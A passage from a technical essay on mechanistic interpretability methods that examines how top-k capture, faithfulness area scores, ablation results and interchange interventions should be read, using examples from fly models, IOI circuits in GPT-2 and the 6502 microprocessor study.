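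By contrast, a local code with a backup should lose an item only when both copies are gone, and retraining on other items shouldn't bring it back. Deleting unused weights wouldn't cause any items to be lost, so there would be nothing to recover. To apply the test to a language model, a researcher could remove many weights with tiny individual effects, retrain the model on half of the facts it had lost, and check whether the other half returned. The lost facts would have to be unrelated to one another, or the model could infer some from the rest. The researcher would also have to rule out general damage, such as a change in the scale of the residual stream, because repairing it would bring back every fact regardless of how the model had stored it.

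## How should top-k capture be read?

Researchers often use top-k capture to describe how concentrated a function is. They rank the components by some score, take the k highest, and report how much those components account for. A typical result is that the top 20 heads hold 44% of the effect. Such a figure can come from any of four measurements, and one of them can be 100% while another is zero.

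As before, v(S) is the score when only the components in S are intact, so v(∅) is the score with everything ablated. N is the full set of components, and T_k is the set of the k highest-scoring components.

share of summed effects = Σ_{j in T_k} |e_j| / Σ_{all j} |e_j|

behaviour kept = [v(T_k) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

damage = [v(N) − v(N without T_k)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

overlap = (number of components in both T_k and R_k) / k

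The share only requires single ablations. The behaviour kept is the faithfulness of a circuit made of the top k components alone, and the damage is the joint effect of removing them. Overlap compares two rankings, where R_k is the top k of a reference ranking. Here are the other three for some simple networks:

| Network | k | Share | Kept | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal components whose effects add | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
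| A chain of 10 components, all essential | 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Two components that can each do the whole job | 1 | No value (0/0) | 100% | 0% |
| 100 components, any 50 of which are enough | 50 | No value (0/0) | 100% | 0% |

The three measurements agree when effects are additive. In the chain, removing one component stops the whole chain from working, although the component's 10% share might suggest that it contributes only a tenth of the result.

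Overlap should be compared with chance. On average, two unrelated rankings of n components share k²/n components in their top k. With 604 components and k = 20, that is 0.66. With 40 components and the same k, it is 10, so a 50% overlap would be no better than chance.

### How much noise captures

Ranking puts the largest values first, so the top k always hold more than an equal share, even if every score is noise. For noise that follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise) around zero, the top fraction q of components holds

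share = exp(−t²/2)

where t is the number of standard deviations that a fraction q of the values exceed in either direction. For the top 1%, t is 2.58 and the share is 3.6%. If effect sizes instead follow an exponential distribution, in which larger effects become steadily rarer, the share is q·(1 − ln q).

| Distribution of effect sizes | Held by top 1% | Held by top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1% | 10% |
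| Gaussian noise | 3.6% | 26% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 33% |
| Lognormal, one standard deviation = a factor of 12 | 57% | 89% |

High top-k capture doesn't show that a network divides neatly into a circuit and a remainder. If the effects follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, the top 1% of components can account for more than half of the total effect even though there is no separate group of important components.

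Noise can also hide a concentrated function. Suppose ten components carry a whole behaviour, with an effect of 0.1 each, and we also measure 10,000 idle components with noise of standard deviation 0.001. The idle components have an average absolute score of about 0.0008, so together they add about 8 to the denominator. The ten real components add 1, so their share is about 1/9, or 11%.

The participation ratio, which measures the effective number of components, has the same problem. It is 10 for the ten components alone, which is correct, but rises to about 730 when the idle ones are included. For n components, Gaussian noise gives a ratio of about 0.64n and exponential effects give 0.5n, so a ratio in the thousands may only mean that the researcher measured thousands of idle components.

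Squaring the effects before summing them helps because it shrinks small values the most, and the ten components then hold 91% of the summed squares. We could also divide their total effect by the joint effect of deleting everything, which gives the correct 100% here. Without such a correction, the ten components' share depends on how many idle components the graph includes. It would be 93% with 100 idle components and 0.1% with a million.

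### Signs and lucky scores

When some effects are negative, top-k capture can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. If ten components raise the score by 0.3 each and ten others lower it by 0.2 each, the net effect is 1. The top ten then account for 300% of the net effect, 100% of the positive effects, or 60% of the absolute effects. The percentage of the net effect grows without limit as the net effect approaches zero.

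Selecting the highest scores favours those that noise happened to push up. Among 10,000 idle components with the same noise as before, the ten highest scores average about 0.0034, so together they seem to supply 3.4% of the behaviour. On new data, the expected total for the same ten components is zero. Ranking the components on one half of the data and measuring their effects on the other half avoids this bias.

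Scores from real models vary enough for this to matter. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) scored edges on ten resamples of the same data. The sign of the score changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, excluding edges whose average score was practically zero.

They also found that a circuit with a higher total score isn't necessarily more faithful. The usual method builds a circuit greedily, adding one high-scoring edge at a time. They replaced it with an exact optimiser that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, the optimiser found sets with much higher totals, but these circuits were not significantly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the gradient-based scores differ from the edges' true importance. Even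 if the score for each individual edge were exact, interactions between edges could prevent a higher total from making the circuit more faithful.

### Area under the curve

Reporting one value of k invites the question of why the researcher chose it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, avoids this by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. If f(k) is the behaviour kept by a circuit with a fraction k of the edges, its two scores are

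CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that help the model do a task well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including behaviour we may not want.

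CPR can exceed 1, or 100%. With the standard greedy method, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 2.49 for GPT-2 on IOI and 5.62 for Gemma-2. Averaged over the circuit sizes, these circuits preferred the right name 2.5 and 5.6 times as strongly as the full models did. A circuit can exceed the full model by leaving out components that lower the right answer's score. Circuits can also have a CPR of 1 without matching the full model. For example, a curve that stays at 1.5 up to half of the edges and at 0.5 after that has a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect copy, but a CMD of 0.5.

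One of the two scores can also improve while the other gets worse. When Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose scores weren't reliably positive or negative, CPR improved in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but CMD got worse in four. In those four, the circuits favoured the right answer more but resembled the full model less.

Both areas are also insensitive to what happens in small circuits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) lists ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the measurements at those sizes with straight lines. Circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the area, while those with less than 1% make up a hundredth of it. A method that recovers the whole behaviour with 0.1% of the edges has a CMD score of 0. One that recovers nothing at 5% and everything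 at 10% needs a circuit 100 times larger, but its score is only 0.074. The CMD scores that Nikankin and colleagues report on test data run from about 0.03 to 0.18, so a difference of 0.074 is easy to overlook. Anyone interested in small circuits needs to see the curve itself.

### FlyHack

Ranking components by their true single effects can still be a poor guide to which ones are enough to produce a behaviour. Dhawan tested this in ten trained fly models, using the single effects of all 604 connection strengths on two behaviours. The first was the model's motion output in the true direction of a drifting grating. The second was its reversed motion output when the grating's light and dark bars swap at every step.

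The top 20 connections were the same in all three repeats of each measurement, so numerical noise in the simulation doesn't affect them. But they did depend on the replacement value. Dhawan compared averages taken from the test movie with averages taken from other movies, and the resulting top 20s shared 16.1 connections on average for one behaviour and 15.5 for the other. That is far more than the 0.66 expected by chance, but four or five of the 20 still changed.

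Only 6.6 and 5.3 connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements: zeros, averages from other movies, and values from the other behaviour. Chance would give about 0.02, so these few are clearly important whichever of the three is used. The rest of each top 20 depended on the choice of replacement.

Rankings can be more stable than this. Liu and colleagues ranked the 16,384 paths leading from one neuron in their digit classifier. When they changed the starting image for the calculation from black to grey, white or an average digit, the top 10, 100 and 1,000 paths generally overlapped by more than 80%.

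Dhawan then kept only the highest-ranked connections and set all the others to zero. He tested each reduced model on eight clips of gratings moving in different directions. A reduced model passed a clip if its direction output was within 45° of the full model's, its speed signal was between half and twice as strong, and there was no runaway activity. Passing six clips counted as reproducing the behaviour.

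| How connections were ranked | Median number needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| True single effect | 320 | 160–604 |
| Integrated gradients | 320 | 80–604 |
| Edge attribution patching | 604 | 320–604 |

So even with a perfect ranking of the single effects, the typical model needed 320 connections, or 53% of the total. Judging by the reported values, the tested sizes seem to have roughly doubled each time. If so, a model listed at 320 may have needed as few as 161.

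This doesn't show that 320 connections contribute equally. The top-ranked connections may not form a complete route from the eye to the output, so the set may have to grow until it happens to include some weak but essential links. Removing hundreds of connections also puts the remaining cells in a state that never occurred in training. A smaller sufficient set might exist, although a greedy search that added connections based on the reduced model's performance found none with up to 60 connections in any of the ten models.

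When the replacement values were averages from the test movie, which leak information about it, the circuit looked tiny. The same search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of the 16 sets of connections it found contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output.

A one-sided score can be just as misleading. Dhawan tried counting a set as a success if it kept more than 80% of the output on a single movie, with no upper limit. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but for some sets the output rose to more than 1,000 times its normal size. On the eight-clip test, these small sets passed at most two clips. A network can keep more than 80% of the output, or have a CPR above 1, and still behave quite unlike the original.

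The size of a circuit also depends on the unit counted. In another test, Dhawan looked for sets of cell types that preserve the tuning of T4 and T5, the fly's main motion-sensitive cells. He started from 21 essential types and added others one by one. In one model, adding four types was enough. Those types brought in 101 connections, 88 of which could be removed. We could describe the result as four extra cell types, 13 extra connections, or 197 of the model's 604 connections.

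The search succeeded in six of the ten models, and in 25 of the 50 in the full collection. Only two of those six still passed when Dhawan also required the T4 and T5 responses to be between half and twice normal strength.

### Heads, weights and paths

A published top-k share is easier to judge next to the shares that noise would produce. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the correct option's name onto another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya often chose the option that now had that name. They replaced the output of each of its 448 attention heads with an average, one head at a time, and measured how much the misleading option's lead shrank. The ten most influential heads accounted for 29% of the summed positive effects, and the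 top 20 accounted for 44%.

Symmetric noise would make about half of the heads look helpful to the shortcut. The top ten of those 224 heads would then hold 13% of the positive total and the top 20 would hold 24%. The real figures are about twice as high, which suggests real but moderate concentration. Here is what happened on separate questions when Khan and colleagues removed the heads together:

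| Heads removed | Share of summed effect | Follows the name, top heads removed | Follows the name, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 29% | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 44% | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| 40 | Not given | 40.6% | 70.0% |
| 80 | Not given | 29.4% | 66.8% |

Removing the heads that hold 44% of the summed effect reduced the shortcut by 13% of its original rate. Part of the gap probably arises because the summed effect is measured on a margin (the misleading option's lead), while the shortcut is measured as a rate. On a second set of questions, with the names shuffled differently, removing 10 heads reduced the rate by 29% and removing 20 reduced it by 44%, the same percentages as their shares of the summed effect. That match may be luck, because the set had only 80 questions and removing five heads had already reduced the rate by 44%.

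Counting heads also makes the shortcut look more spread out than other measures do, because the shortcut depends on many heads but on only one kind of connection in a few layers. Each option has a marker token where the model computes that option's score. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in four of the 28 layers. This cut the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 19.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 90%. Removing the top 80 heads reduced the shortcut rate less and lowered ordinary accuracy to 41.9%.

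The virtual weights of the one-layer transformer are far more concentrated. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Turner and colleagues measured a weight's helpfulness as the rise in loss from deleting it, then added up the positive values across the 7,765 weights they had sampled. About 190 weights, or 2.43%, held 90% of this "helpfulness mass", and 13.6% held 99%. Since 47.6% of the weights had positive averages, these are the top 5.1% and 28.6% of the helpful weights. If the values were Gaussian noise, those top fractions would hold 15% and 57% of the mass.

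But keeping 90% of the mass could still leave out a lot. If we scale the sample up to all 331 million virtual weights, the positive effects add up to about 6.1 nats, and the missing 10% comes to 0.6 nats. The effects of harmful weights add up to about 0.5 nats, so removing those weights too might make up for most of that loss, provided the effects are additive. Turner and colleagues expect that they aren't when many weights are removed at once, and say it's difficult to know whether 90% or 99% is the better guide.

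They couldn't test the top 2.43% directly because they had measured helpfulness only for a sample. In the closest test, described earlier, keeping only the most effective 1% of the weights badly damaged the model. This result doesn't contradict the 90% figure, since the test used a different ranking and a set less than half as large. But it shows that a share of summed helpfulness can't replace testing the pruned model.

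Liu and colleagues measured how many parts of their digit classifier are needed to cover half of its output. They needed close to 10% of the neurons in a layer, about 1% of the edges in a layer, or less than 0.1% of the paths from input to output. They conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. This is true of the percentages, but the counts rise from neurons to edges to paths. With 128 neurons in each hidden layer, 10% is about 13 neurons. One percent of the 16,384 edges between two hidden layers is about 160, and 0.1% of the network's 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million.

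The percentage of parts needed to capture a given share of the total tends to shrink as the parts get finer, because the differences between parts multiply. Suppose neurons' contributions are lognormal and the top 10% account for half of the total. If an edge's contribution were the product of two independent neurons' contributions, the top 3.5% of edges would account for half of the total. For paths through three neurons, the figure would be 1.3%. Liu and colleagues report even smaller percentages, so multiplication explains only part of the drop.

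Cancellation probably explains some of the rest. Liu and colleagues define coverage as a set's total contribution divided by the network's net output. If positive paths add up to 5 and negative ones to −4, the net output is 1. A set of positive paths contributing 0.5 then covers half the net output, though it holds only a tenth of the positive total. In a separate analysis of neurons in the first hidden layer, they found about three times as much cancellation among paths as among edges. Greater cancellation can therefore make paths look more concentrated.

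Coverage adds up contributions in the intact network, so it isn't an ablation effect either. Liu and colleagues compared the two for the paths through one neuron. They replaced all the positive paths at once, then all the negative ones, then every path, and each time the output changed by about as much as the summed contributions predicted. They didn't report how much of the output remains when only the top 0.1% of paths are intact.

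This table compares the reported figures with the two baselines. The fractions for Laya and the virtual weights count only components with positive effects.

| Components | Top fraction | Reported | Gaussian noise | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya's heads | 4.5% | 29% | 13% | 18% |
| Laya's heads | 8.9% | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| Virtual weights | 5.1% | 90% | 15% | 20% |
| Virtual weights | 28.6% | 99% | 57% | 64% |
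| Neurons in the digit classifier | 10% | 50% | 26% | 33% |
| Edges in the digit classifier | 1% | 50% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Paths in the digit classifier | 0.1% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Every figure is above both baselines. The digit classifier's figures need the most caution because their denominator is a net output, while the baselines' denominator is a sum of absolute values.

The top k units at one level also don't reliably lead to the top k at another. Liu and colleagues had to examine about 100 times as many paths as they wanted to find all the strongest ones when they followed the strongest edges from layer to layer, and about 10,000 times as many when they followed the strongest neurons. *MIB* partly adjusts for the choice of unit with a weighted edge count, in which an edge counts for less if the circuit includes only some of the neurons at its source.

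### Twenty edges or twelve thousand

Removing a few components can destroy a behaviour that takes thousands of components to reproduce. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) examined how four language models choose between words for people and words for things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". They measured this preference as the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

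The researchers ranked edges with a gradient-based estimate and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. A faithfulness of 1 means the full model's normal score, and 0 means its score on the partner prompt. They then cut only the top 20 edges in the full model, replacing each edge's value with its value from the partner prompt. As a control, they cut other groups of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, including 100 random samples.

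| Model | Edges in the 85% circuit | Faithfulness, top 20 cut | Lowest faithfulness, another 20 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

This control is demanding because the other groups also contain high-ranked edges, and it shows that the top 20 stand out even among those. The circuit would appear to have 20 edges if we reported only the damage, but thousands if we reported only how much behaviour was kept.

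The percentages are also misleading for comparing circuit sizes. Qwen's circuit has nine times as many edges as GPT-2's and more than twice as many as Gemma's. Punzo and colleagues describe it as much smaller than the others because it needs 1.74% of the model's edges, while the other models' circuits need between 7% and 13%. That percentage is low because Qwen's full graph has far more edges.

In GPT-2, cutting the top 20 edges removes 99% of the behaviour, and cutting the most damaging group of other edges removes 29%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of a fixed total. We would expect this if the top edges feed the others, as in the chain of essential components.

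One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP. The two prompts differ only in their verb, and the difference between the two kinds of verb is already visible in the first layer's input. If the top edges carry the verb into the model, cutting them replaces it with the partner prompt's verb, which is almost the same as changing the prompt. The model would then give the partner's answer even if everything after those edges worked normally. Consistent with this, the first MLP adds little directly to the final preference, and most of the strongest direct contributions come from later MLPs.

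Punzo and colleagues also searched for a backup circuit after removing the top 20 edges, and the best one they found had a faithfulness below 0.06. They take this as further evidence that the removed edges are necessary. But if those edges carry the information about the verb into the circuit, no later component could restore the right answer without them, even if the later steps have backups. A search for those backups would have to keep the edges that bring in the verb and remove later ones.

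## What can ablation establish about a mechanism?

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated. Neither property implies the other. If a network contains two full copies of a mechanism, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. When a behaviour depends on several parts acting in sequence, each part is necessary but can't produce the behaviour alone.

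We may know that a part is necessary and sufficient for a function without knowing how the part works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an imaginary researcher tests a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. The ones that can't display video all have damage to the video card, so the card is necessary for the display. But the researcher still doesn't know how the card turns data into a picture.

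| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one part does a lot of damage | The intact network depends on this part, for these inputs and this replacement value | Whether the part carries information or only supplies a constant, and whether other tasks need it too |
| Deleting one part does little damage | The intact network can lose this part at little cost to this score | Whether the part is idle, does a small share, has a backup or has effects that cancel |
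| Deleting a group does a lot of damage | The network needs something in the group | Which members matter, and whether they share the work or back each other up |
| A circuit works alone | These parts can produce the behaviour when the rest are ablated | Whether the intact network produces it in the same way |

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand and that is nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, deleted them one at a time, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Deleting any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and deleting any one of another 1,565 stopped none of them. For some of the rest, deletion stopped only one game.

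A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong still helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Donkey Kong happens to be the only one of these three games that can't start without it, and a fourth game might need it too, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect are just as easy to misinterpret, because the test recorded only whether a game appeared on the screen. Removing a transistor could leave that result unchanged because these games never use the instruction it supports, or because the removal causes an error only later in play.

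Jonas and Kording suggest that the deletions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. That is hard to arrange in an animal, but researchers can choose a neural network's inputs freely. The IOI prompts are an attempt at this, since they all involve the same small task.

Jonas and Kording consider even perfect localisation only a first step. Engineers understand the chip at several levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form an adder, and the adder belongs to a unit that carries out instructions from memory. One test of whether we understand a region this well is whether we could replace it with an artificial part built from our description.

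### Damaging but not specific

A circuit in a language model can have the same problem as the Donkey Kong transistor. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) looked for circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

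For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more damage than zeroing the same number and type of randomly chosen parts, so these circuits were necessary by the usual standard. For each task, Li and Subramani also zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks. They ran everything with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The table gives the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit minus the average it lost without another task's circuit.

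| Parts | Scoring method | Extra loss from a task's own circuit | Average example's parts found in the task circuit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Individual neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Individual neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

When circuits were made of whole heads and MLPs, deleting another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as deleting the circuit for that task. Comparisons with randomly chosen components can't reveal this problem, because components that every task needs will also matter more than random ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLPs and three heads. One of those heads sent about eight times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the prompt.

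Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but the neurons involved changed from example to example, so a fixed list of them described only a small part of what the model used on any one example.

A shared component can still be part of how the model performs a task, just as the chip's adder is part of how it runs Donkey Kong. Li and Subramani suggest that reusing components may help models generalise. But if deleting a head makes the model fail at IOI, that doesn't show the head is specialised for IOI. The components found only in the addition circuit come closer to being specialised, since deleting them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

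### Many circuits for one task

Many researchers have written as if each task had only one circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) accepted that many circuits can be equally faithful, but argued that a circuit should be "relatively unique" if it is also complete, meaning it leaves out nothing the model uses for the task.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples in GPT-2 small. They searched for IOI circuits that work with all other edges set to zero, and penalised a new search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Cutting either circuit out of the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

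Each circuit therefore looks both necessary and sufficient, but they can't be two independent mechanisms running side by side. Cutting the smaller circuit leaves 93% of the larger one's edges in place, yet the model fails. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share. Alternatively, the thousands of other open edges may interfere with the larger circuit, so that it works only when they are switched off. Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are already active when the model runs normally, but these tests don't establish that.

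They also ran 20 searches, which produced circuits averaging 929 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core. But 20 unrelated sets of this size should have no edges in common, and a circuit of those 11 edges alone produced the right name on over 90% of the prompts. The circuits therefore seem to share a small core, while their other edges vary from one search to the next.

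Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three edges, which alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing those three from the larger circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80%. When they divided the prompts by the order of the names, they did find accurate circuits without the three edges. But a fixed order makes the task easier, because if the right answer is always the second name, a circuit can choose it by position without detecting which name is repeated.

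In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is odd because the edges form a single chain, which one cut already breaks. The second cut must lower accuracy through other routes in the model.

The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. That head is one of GPT-2's negative heads, which normally lower the right name's logit. It may favour the right name here because the three-edge circuit leaves out everything that normally directs the head's attention. If so, the head would attend equally to all earlier tokens and lower the logit of each. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", it would lower "Mary" twice and "John" once, so the circuit would favour "John" because that name appears less often.

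Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the edges' contributions add up and the right answer only has to score higher than the alternative, many different sets of edges will be enough. Suppose a model has 100 equal components and any ten are enough to put the right answer ahead. There are about 17 trillion ten-component circuits, and two chosen at random share one component on average. They all pass because the function is distributed and the test is easy.

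A stricter test leaves fewer possible circuits. With one search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had 6.4% of their combined edges in common when the circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. The overlap rose to 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. Much of the variety therefore comes from using a test that requires circuits to reproduce very little of the model's behavior.

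### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two different circuits can also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contained a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and the model had to supply the next word in the sequence. The prompts used words from one of four frequency bands or a mixture, which made five conditions. The researchers found 75 circuits by searching three times per condition in each model.

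The searches often found different edges even for the same frequency band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet a circuit from one search worked about as well on the prompts from another search as on the prompts from its own search.

Makou and colleagues then added the edges found for just one condition to the edges common to all conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, so the supposedly specialised edges were useful almost everywhere. In the four larger models, edges found for at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits.

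These tests can also detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and giving a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of the models, and the circuits for the two rules then differed in structure and performance.

This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can share a mechanism. But it doesn't settle whether GPT-2's IOI circuits, which overlap far less, share one. If the three-edge circuit does work by counting names, it uses a different mechanism from the name movers.

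Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit can seem to work alone because the test keeps edges that aren't part of it. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. In the largest model, this rule raised the accuracy of the common edges by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the resulting accuracy came from edges outside the proposed circuit.

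### An inference from 20 random heads

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used ablation to argue that a function is distributed in a version of Geneformer with 324 attention heads in 18 layers. Suppressing one gene in a cell changes the activity of some others. Kendiukhov tested whether the attention between the suppressed gene and each other gene could predict which ones would change.

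The score is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links between genes, zeroed the top heads, and compared the results with those for random heads:

| Heads removed | Score, top-ranked heads removed | Score, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.704 |
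| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Removing the top 50 heads had no statistically significant effect, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concluded that the predictive signal is spread across the network and called this "distributed redundancy".

The random results are a weak basis for this conclusion. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score by 0.007, or about 3.5% of its margin above chance, but removing 50 barely changed it. If the signal were spread evenly over the heads, removing 50 should have lowered the score more than removing 20. The p-value for the 20 heads (below 10⁻⁸) comes from comparing 280 gene-suppression experiments, all with the same heads removed. It shows that those particular heads affect the score, but another random 20 might not. In three repeats of a separate random test, the drop ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0028.

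The top-ranked heads may also have been unable to affect the score. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, which suggests that Kendiukhov measured attention there throughout. If so, nothing later in the network could change the result, including layer 13's own MLP, which comes after its attention heads. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, changed the score by exactly zero, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Attention matches the regulatory database best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score, whereas about 70% of randomly chosen heads would come before layer 13.

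Here is how the controls bear on the possible reasons for the small effect:

| Possible reason | Do the controls exclude it? |
|---|---|
| The ablation barely changed the network | Yes. Both the internal activations and the final output changed |
| No ablation can change the score | Yes. Removing 20 random heads or the layer-8 MLP lowered it |
| The top 50 heads back each other up | Yes, since removing all 50 together had little effect |
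| Heads outside the top 50 act as backups | No |
| The top heads come after the layer that supplies the score | No |
| A few heads matter, but the ranking missed them | No |
| The score mostly reflects simple properties of genes | No, and other results in the study support it |

Kendiukhov checked that the ablations changed the network. Disrupting the top-ranked heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. This shows that the top heads affect the output, but we might also expect this result from heads close to the output, so the check doesn't help with the question of layers.

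Ranking genes only by how much their activity varies gave a score of 0.881, far above the score for attention. Adding attention to a predictor based on simple gene properties like this one didn't improve it. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, a case where the method recovers a known regulatory mechanism.

A better test of distribution would measure the model's final output, rank the heads by their measured effects on it, and remove many random sets of heads of each size from the same layers as the top heads. A steady decline, whichever heads were removed, would make the case for a distributed function much stronger.

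### Predicting the result of an intervention

A claim about mechanism should predict something more specific than a fall in accuracy, which fits almost any account of what a component does. Researchers should write the prediction down before they run the test. For example, if the three-edge IOI circuit works by counting names, it should choose "Mary" on a prompt that mentions John three times and Mary twice, whatever the sentence means. If it doesn't, the counting explanation is wrong, even though the circuit still scores 86.7% on the original prompts.

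Causal abstraction is a framework for making such predictions about the steps of an algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its intermediate variables to a part of the network, and runs the network on a base input and a source input. An interchange intervention then replaces one part's activations in the base run with those from the source run. If the proposed match is correct, the network's output should be what the algorithm gives for the base input when the matching variable takes its value from the source input.

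Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by storing the sum of the first two in a certain group of neurons and then adding the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 9. If we run the network on the base input but give those neurons their activations from the source input, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons instead hold the sum of the last two numbers, the answer should be 1 + 14 = 15. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages would probably make the answer wrong in both cases, so we couldn't use ablation to tell the two algorithms apart.

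The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b, with part P taken from s) = A(b, with variable Z taken from s) ]

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, b and s are the base and source inputs, and n is the number of pairs. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Makou and colleagues used such swaps to check whether their models process rare and common words the same way. They replaced the whole residual stream at the final token with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did almost equally well. Later layers can evidently use the signal from either band. But by late in the model, the residual stream at the final token contains the answer itself, so a swap there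 would succeed even if the models had found the answer differently for rare and common words. Swapping an earlier step, such as the signal that marks which word to copy, would better test whether the mechanism is shared.

An algorithm can pass an interchange test without being the only one that fits. Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and checked every possible explanation. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Researchers can rule out some algorithms by testing inputs for which they predict different answers, like the 12 and 15 in the addition example.

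Interchange tests also work for a variable spread over many components. If 1,000 neurons jointly hold the first sum, swapping one might not change the answer, but swapping all 1,000 should give 12. Deleting all 1,000 could only show that the network needs something in the group, whereas getting 12 after the swap would be evidence that the group holds the sum.
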